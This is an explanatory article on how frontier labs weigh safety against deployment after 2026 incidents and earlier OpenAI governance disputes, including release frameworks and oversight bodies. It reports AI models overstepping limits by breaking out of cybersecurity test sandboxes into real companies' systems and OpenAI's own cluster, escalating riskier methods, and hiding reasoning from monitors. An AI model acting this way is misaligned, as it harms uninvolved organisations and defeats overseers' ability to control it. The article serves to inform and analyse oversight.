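# Safety versus deployment: internal debates at frontier AI labs after serious security incidents

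## What is being decided, and how outsiders know about it

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the most prominent; Google, Meta and Microsoft compete with them. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had broken into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking skill, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*.

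A lab that finds such an incident must choose whether to continue as before, continue with added controls, delay its next model, restrict who may use it, or stop. People inside the labs have long disagreed about when safety should override the schedule, and after the breaches they had particular models and training runs to disagree about.

### Four decisions behind one word

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own models, found that most of the definitions of "deploy" it examined could extend beyond public or commercial release, and some explicitly included a company's internal use. Most people, though, take "deployment" to mean putting a model on sale. In practice, a lab makes at least four decisions about a model, and it can decide each one differently.

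One decision concerns training. Much of the recent gain in ability comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. After its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI halted RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued training at a smaller scale, so the pause was only partial.

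A lab also decides whether its own staff may use a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which it had no plans to sell but which employees used "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks the model carries out over many steps by itself). Internal use has its own risks, because Anthropic's models write a large share of its code and do some of its safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's warning to prospective shareholders that misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends or permits) could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in future models.

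A lab can then give access to selected partners, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model it judged too capable at hacking for public release. The last option is to release the model to everyone, though a lab can still restrict some of its functions. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would soon make its Astra model available but would at first limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

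Keeping these decisions separate matters because rejecting one may not reduce the danger in another. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so withholding it from customers would not have prevented the attack.

The decisions also differ in visibility. Anyone can see a release, but a training run or a model in internal use leaves hardly any public trace, and the law seldom requires one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI companies with drug makers, who must give the US regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing. Most duties on AI companies begin only when a system goes out to external users. Outsiders therefore learn of a training pause when the company announces it, and they cannot independently confirm how much stopped.

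### Why labs test models with the safeguards off

Safeguards are measures that block or limit harmful use: a model's trained refusals, classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs), monitoring, and limits on access. Labs usually remove some of them for a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. With the safeguards on, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that a safeguard blocked it. The lab needs to know which, because the result determines how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement on the Hugging Face breach that it had switched off the production classifiers to estimate the models' maximum ability.

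When a model is tested without safeguards, safety depends mostly on the sandbox, the isolated computing environment that should keep the model's actions from reaching other systems. Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In the incidents it reported, containment failed because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a firm that supplied the test environments, left an internet connection open. The model had been told there was none.

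Cybersecurity tests strain a sandbox more than most other tests would, because the assigned task is itself an attack. Anthropic added in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Three organisations were affected. A failure that rare would probably not appear in a small trial.

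Impossible tasks increase the risk. The test behind the Hugging Face breach contained 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed on a message board they improvised during the test. The models rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they spent more effort. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of danger, but had not applied them to these evaluations. It later estimated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

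OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure on this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the ordinary safeguards of the public ChatGPT product, namely its instructions and surrounding software. That is a good reason not to treat a test incident as a forecast of what customers will encounter. The result is less reassuring about misuse, because the experiment measured what a model does unprompted, not what it does for a customer who sets out to defeat the safeguards.

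### Models that get out and people who get in

The phrase "serious security incident" covers two kinds of event that call for different decisions. In one, a model acts outside the limits its developers set, as in the cases above. In the other, people steal something from the lab, either by breaking in or by abusing access they already have. The most valuable thing they can steal is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the lab's filters and monitoring.

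Once a model's weights are stolen, the lab no longer controls whether the model is released, and delaying the official launch does not recover the copy. The useful decisions come before a theft, when the lab chooses who can access the weights and whether to train a model worth stealing before its defences are ready. When a model breaks out, the lab has to ask whether it would do the same thing when customers use it, and the answer directly affects whether to release it.

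Work on one danger can also leave the other unaddressed. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security effort, partly because Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, and paused most new product features. Anthropic later acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, which is where its models escaped.

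A single event can involve both dangers. During the July breach, OpenAI's models also intruded on the company's own systems, gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to ship

The argument for delay is that a lab may not know how its next model will behave. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. Delay helps if the lab uses the time to find out how the model will behave, which OpenAI said was the purpose of its smaller training runs.

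These incidents also harm people who never agreed to take part in a test. A malicious software package that a Claude model published during one test ran on 15 real systems. In another test, a Claude model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. When a lab weighs speed against safety, it is partly weighing its own gain against other people's losses, which do not appear in its accounts unless someone complains or sues.

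Lost trust, on the other hand, does affect the company itself. Within weeks of the disclosures, fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it may have broken the law, and protesters had gathered outside one of its offices, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had supported the attempt to remove its chief executive in 2023, told the newspaper that the companies "are not taking the time to do things well".

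The labs also have financial reasons to deploy their models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the company's share prospectus, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its computing commitments as roughly $800 billion. Those commitments depend on enormous sales, and an unreleased model brings in no revenue. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when the summer's incidents came to light. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This duty permits restraint, but it does not specify how much revenue the company should give up to avoid a given risk.

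Staff and executives also argue that if a careful lab slows down alone, a less careful one takes the lead and the world is no safer. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its power to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company now distinguishes pacing within one company, where managers put safety ahead of speed in particular decisions, from pacing across the industry, which needs government and competitors to agree. The argument about rivals has some force, but its users sometimes overstate it. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it was slowing Astra. A week later, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI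 safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI still kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August, so a lab can evidently wait some weeks without a matching commitment from its main rival, though none has tried waiting a year.

Labs also learn things from releasing a model that they don't learn from internal testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that public scrutiny exposes problems and that companies often respond with improvements, a check that is missing when a model is only used internally. This works best for faults that a company can correct after the fact, and is a poor way to discover dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into a hospital's computer systems.

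The remaining argument for shipping is that models that can find security flaws can help defenders repair them before attackers arrive, and that rival or freely downloadable models will soon reach similar ability. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender" in OpenAI's announcement that its models had attacked his company. By then, Hugging Face's team had begun using open-source models to contain the intrusion. Defenders need capable tools, but this case does not show that they need the newest one from a particular lab. The argument also does not require a general release, since a lab can give security teams access first.

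### What outsiders have to go on

Almost nobody outside the labs has witnessed these arguments. The public knows about them through company statements, open letters, resignations, anonymously sourced press reports and financial filings.

Company statements contain the most detail, but the company chooses what goes into them. In September 2026, OpenAI still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). When OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood to examine the Hugging Face breach, it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the trouble had begun in May. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also notes that OpenAI's account left out the exact instructions it had given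 the models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside team of three people who worked on the premises for a total of six days.

The companies' explanations also change over time. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later it listed two alignment problems alongside the operational one. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening safeguards "in response to this incident" and, separately, in response to Astra's abilities. Neither pair of statements is a flat contradiction, but they show that a single statement is weak evidence of a company's motives.

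Open letters are useful evidence because their signers are named. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to find a way to slow development if it became too fast. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it, so a signature does not show that an employee opposed management. The signers also addressed their request to the government, not to their employers.

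Resigning means giving up a job, which makes a resignation more persuasive. Marks, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and had worked among its senior employees, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). But someone worried enough to leave may not be a typical judge of those who stay. People can also resign for several reasons at once. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) mentioned that another Anthropic researcher left in February 2026 partly to write poetry.

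The most dramatic claims about internal debate come from anonymous sources. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions. Some wanted the strongest models kept inside the companies, and some wanted training to end. These sources are self-selected, because an alarmed employee has a reason to call a reporter, while a colleague who is content with the schedule has none and would risk their job by doing so. The report is therefore good evidence that the dispute exists, but it doesn't reliably show how many people are on each side. Some of the report's claims have support elsewhere. For example, sources told Mills that advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning from monitors, and Anthropic had told investors a month earlier that its models had become better at concealing their objectives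 or behaviour.

That admission appeared in the prospectus, where false statements carry legal penalties. But a company also has a legal motive to list every danger it can imagine, because investors who were warned have a weaker claim if they sue later. Managers may therefore not expect every risk they list. Nolan thought the prospectus's risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thought it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

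Even a confirmed delay is hard to interpret. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them, so its absence from the market need not reflect a safety decision. *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that companies may come to hold back their best systems for competitive gain. Public alarm can also benefit labs that keep their weights private, because it makes lawmakers worry about models that anyone can download, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out. But warnings should not all be read as salesmanship. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that some of Anthropic's own investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about catastrophe, presumably because they were concerned about the share price.

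## 2019 to 2024: early disputes over release and security at OpenAI

Years before any model broke out of a test, OpenAI's staff, directors and critics were arguing about how carefully it released its models and how well it guarded its secrets. The models could do far less harm then, and the first public dispute was over one that could barely stay coherent.

### GPT-2 and the case for holding back

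In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. The company withheld the full model and its source code, citing the risk of malicious use, but let selected news outlets try a demonstration. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, immediately, two larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

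Most of the objectors thought the company was being too cautious. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), academic researchers called the warnings overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The editors of one AI publication wrote an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI made the decision alone, and outsiders could not properly check its claims of danger without access to the model.

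OpenAI later came to agree with some of its critics. In a March 2025 post on safety, it attributed its handling of GPT-2 to an outdated belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. The company said this belief had led its researchers to practise by "treating the systems of today with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now favoured "iterative deployment", which meant releasing models, watching how people use them and adjusting the safeguards.

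Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had taken part in the 2019 discussions, accused the company of rewriting history. He said GPT-2 was an early example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released it in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also said that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. The release schedule supports his description of the deployment as iterative. It is less clear whether the caution was necessary, since the lack of misuse could mean that the model was harmless or that the delay gave people time to prepare.

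Brundage was more worried about future launch decisions than about the past one. He thought the post set up a burden of proof under which staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a launch, and would otherwise "just keep shipping". Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said the company's approach of learning from releases works best when each model differs only slightly from the last, and that this may not be true of OpenAI's models. The company did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

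Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, attributed the split to concerns over safety.

### The India test and the board's distrust

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit that the companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Microsoft cited GPT-4 as a model that had gone through this review.

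It did not mention that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead without the joint board's approval. Microsoft ran the test in India before the model's release, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by Windows Central. An independent OpenAI director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended without telling the directors about it.

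Microsoft was also trying out its new Bing chatbot in India in late 2022, probably as part of the same testing. Semafor found that the chatbot told one user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote on a Microsoft forum that the company should remove the chatbot or fix it completely, and the customer service representative who answered seemed not to know what the product was. Futurism noted that these complaints began more than two months before the chatbot's Western launch, after which it was just as belligerent to American users. A safety review might have caught the problem earlier, though Microsoft had already received the complaints and launched anyway.

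The directors had a second reason to doubt what they were told. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the Journal's reporting.

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The next month Toner told the Journal that the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). So the crisis was not a fight over whether to release a particular model, but trust and release decisions are hard to separate. Directors cannot oversee a model's release if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about which reviews it has passed, and at least two of the board's grievances concerned this.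 When Toner first spoke at length, in May 2024, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, Fortune (2024) reported.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 that she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all mental work), according to reporting cited in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). In 2026, in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, an early funder, she testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported.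 The jury rejected Musk's suit, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), but the case was about OpenAI's shift toward profit, so the verdict does not establish whether Murati's recollection is correct.

The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but it could not run the company without its staff. Hundreds of employees threatened to resign, and Altman was back within days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. Any later board considering overruling management on a release will remember what happened.

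### The 2023 intrusion and the Aschenbrenner memo

The same board had dealt with a break-in earlier in 2023. The public learned of it only in July 2024, from a New York Times article that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). A hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the stolen material was information about how the models worked, not a copy of one that the thief could run.

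Executives told employees about the hack at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the directors. They decided against telling the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and so saw no threat to national security. This account comes from two people who spoke to the Times anonymously, though OpenAI confirmed in its reply that there had been an incident and that the board knew of it.

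The first reason fits a leak of personal data better than a theft of technical secrets. Customers need to know when a company loses their details, but the people with a stake in this theft were those who might one day face a rival or a government using OpenAI's methods. The second reason depended on the company's own judgement of who the hacker was, which investigators had no chance to check. In the executives' favour, the secrets were probably not very dangerous at the time. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that AI systems were not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Even Daniela Amodei, by then Anthropic's president, said that the theft of her company's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm.

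Some employees, however, feared that China or another adversary could steal technology that might later endanger national security, and they asked how seriously the company took its defences. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, argued in a memo to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The intrusion gives his argument some support, since a state would have far more resources than a lone hacker. It is weaker evidence about the best-protected systems, which this hacker never entered.

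OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024, and he and the company disagree about why. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the company had fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, and that "this did not lead to his separation".

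Aschenbrenner agreed that OpenAI's official reason for firing him was leaking, but he called the dismissal politically motivated. He gave a fuller account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024. He said the company had formally warned him for taking the memo to directors and, when it fired him, told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. He said the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive.

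The accounts also conflict on dates. Bourgeois disputed Aschenbrenner's description of OpenAI's security, particularly of the intrusion, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". Aschenbrenner said on the podcast that he first showed the memo to colleagues and sent it to directors only after a major security incident a few weeks later. The Times took him to mean the messaging breach. Either at least one of the two accounts has the order of events wrong, or the Times misread him and there was a second serious incident that OpenAI has not described.

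Neither side denies that he wrote the memo or that he shared a document outside the company. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have fired him just for sharing the document, and only its personnel records could show that. His account is specific, but he and OpenAI each have an obvious interest in being believed. Even without knowing the answer, colleagues could be put off raising similar concerns, because they could see that someone had complained to the board about security and had lost his job within about a year.

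OpenAI was more open about attacks in 2024 than it had been in 2023. In October 2024 it announced that a suspected China-based group had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI employees, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI's defences stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate accounts. However, a company risks little by disclosing an attack that failed.

### May 2024: nine days of testing and a run of departures

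Complaints about haste became much more pointed with GPT-4o, a model for text, speech and images that OpenAI launched in May 2024. Sources cited by Fortune (2024) said staff had nine days to test its safety. Others told The Washington Post that the company had invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

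Nine days may be enough, depending on how many tests there are, how many people run them and how much the new model differs from the last. The party is more telling, if the sources are right about it, because once managers have set a date and told everyone to celebrate, a tester who finds a problem has to argue for stopping something already under way. The testers' objections became public only after the launch.

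In the week of the launch, OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. One was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a co-founder, who had led the board's push against Altman in November. The other, Jan Leike, explained his resignation publicly, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

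Other people support Leike's complaint about computing power. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that the company never kept this promise. OpenAI still had three years to deliver when it closed the team, and closing it ended any prospect of that.

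More people left around the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, said he no longer trusted the leadership to handle AGI responsibly. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, warned that technology companies can weaken the people trying to hold them accountable by dividing them. Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that such exits were strong evidence that the company had abandoned safety work. OpenAI had the best models to study and the most influence over the outcome, so, Salib reasoned, researchers who really feared the technology would leave only if they had concluded that the company had given up on safety.

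This goes too far, since a resignation can have several motives. Leike, for example, soon joined Anthropic to do similar work. Goldman pointed out that dozens of people still worked on safety at OpenAI, though she wondered whether they felt able to speak up. Still, Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had focused on long-term risks had left.

### The "right to warn", and what remained

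The departures exposed another grievance, that OpenAI had been asking people who left to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When the terms leaked in May 2024, Altman apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and promised to drop the condition. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

On 4 June thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and two had ties to Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know far more about their systems' dangers than they are required to disclose, and that ordinary whistleblower laws are of little use because they protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks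 involve no crime.

The signers asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff criticise them openly. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed. The letter allowed companies to protect trade secrets, but in AI these overlap a good deal with information about risks, since a description of what a model can do may be both a warning and a commercial secret. These rules would plainly have permitted Aschenbrenner's memo to the board, but it is less clear whether they would have permitted the document he sent to outside researchers.

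OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate mattered. It pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and to its new Safety and Security Committee. The board had formed the committee a week earlier to advise it on the risks of powerful AI (Nover, *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*). By then the company also had a Preparedness Framework, a written policy that ties dangerous abilities to required safeguards. These measures gave worried employees more places inside the company to take a complaint.

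OpenAI did not accept a general right to take concerns outside the company. In 2023, Altman rebuked Toner, then a director, over a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. Brundage left in October 2024, and Fortune counted him among several people at OpenAI who had run into difficulty over research they wanted to publish. OpenAI disbanded his team, which had advised the company on its readiness for AGI, and reassigned its members. The issue remained unresolved in 2026, when three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said that their treatment could deter colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026).

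## 2023 to mid-2026: the rules and bodies that decide whether a model ships

By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had a written procedure for deciding whether a model was safe enough to release. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. Each company lists in advance the abilities it would consider dangerous, tests its new models for them, and plans stronger safeguards for models that have them. The companies differ over who makes the final decision and whether anyone can reverse it.

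### High and Critical at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* took effect in April 2025 and covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up the research that produces better AI). OpenAI chose them because they could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model could break into several companies and cost them millions of dollars without coming near that threshold.

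A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase a danger that already exists. In cybersecurity, this means it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate both the search for useful flaws and the attacks that exploit them. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft, and have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. It must also have safeguards against misalignment before using the model internally on a large scale.

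The Critical threshold is for dangers without precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can do either of two things. One is to find and build, without human help, working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) The other is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a broad goal.

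A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be. It committed to halting further development of any such model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached the Critical level.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Test results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from several parts of OpenAI. The SAG judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

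The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can act without waiting for the SAG, which OpenAI specified cannot "filibuster". The SAG is therefore advisory, and its influence depends on how willing the chief executive is to listen.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the main check on OpenAI's management. In September 2024 the company turned it into an independent oversight committee of the board. The Decoder listed its members as Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, a director since before the 2023 crisis; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Management briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major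 releases. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit went well beyond catastrophes and could include a chatbot that damages people's mental health.

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation under the control of its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model meets every requirement in OpenAI's own framework. Its chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all board meetings and see the directors'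 papers.

The two states also required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI also agreed that within a year a second director, besides Kolter, would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose but a substantial improvement on the original plan in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

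Kolter testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that other launches had slipped because the committee wanted more information first. He said management had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quoted the testimony, noted that the public still did not know when or why the committee had intervened. The lack of pushback shows that management takes the committee seriously, but it is still unclear who would prevail if management refused a request.

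### One model, rated twice

Suppose OpenAI trains a model called Larch (an invented name) and plans to sell it. During training, staff forecast that Larch will reach High in cybersecurity, and they start work on safeguards. Evaluators then run automated tests on a version of Larch that almost never refuses a request. They put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG. The SAG can decide whether Larch has crossed the threshold or ask for a slower study, perhaps with human experts. In this case, it rates Larch High.

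Staff next write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways Larch could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each one, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The SAG finds that the monitoring misses too many harmful requests and recommends that only vetted security firms get access until the monitoring improves. The chief executive can overrule this recommendation by accepting the remaining risk and approving a general release. The SAG cannot appeal, but any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework or ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's advice.

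The SSC can still stop the launch or demand stronger safeguards, but Larch goes on sale if it does nothing. Nothing in the published terms of the October agreements allows the chief executive to overrule the committee. The full nonprofit board could presumably change the committee's members or powers, but OpenAI would have to notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

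Suppose the tests show that Larch can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without help. The SAG rates Larch Critical, and OpenAI must decide whether to keep training it. Under the framework, the SAG should recommend a halt. The chief executive again makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation.

The chief executive also has considerable control over how long a halt lasts. The halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI changes the framework the same way it approves a launch, in that the SAG recommends and management decides. Management can therefore lift the halt by adopting a standard it believes Larch meets. OpenAI faced a similar situation in the summer of 2026, when it rated Astra Critical before updating the framework.

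It is less clear whether the SSC could prolong the halt. The strongest measure the two states named was halting a release. They also gave the committee oversight of model development, and its approval right may extend to training runs, but OpenAI has not published the contract defining this right. Alternatively, OpenAI's board could prolong the halt by reversing a management decision, as the framework allows, but a majority of directors would have to learn of the decision in time and be willing to overrule the chief executive.

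### If a rival releases first

If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements for that kind of ability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

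The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if an attacker can use an equally capable model that has none. This is reasonable for misuse, but it is a poor justification for relaxing safeguards against misalignment, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to break out of a test.

The conditions prevent OpenAI's safeguards from falling below those of its least careful competitor, which may be a weak guarantee. OpenAI also decides itself whether it has met them. The public announcement is the most useful condition, since outsiders could at least object. But the SAG already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models, in its ordinary assessments of safeguards. A competitor's release could therefore influence a recommendation without OpenAI invoking the clause.

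### Anthropic's officer and its Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and on the training and release plans that follow from it. The officer also carries out and interprets the policy, approves relevant training and release decisions, and receives reports of possible violations. On paper this is a stronger position than the SAG's, because the officer shares the decision instead of advising on it. But Anthropic has no written rule for what happens if the two disagree, and the chief executive runs the company that employs the officer.

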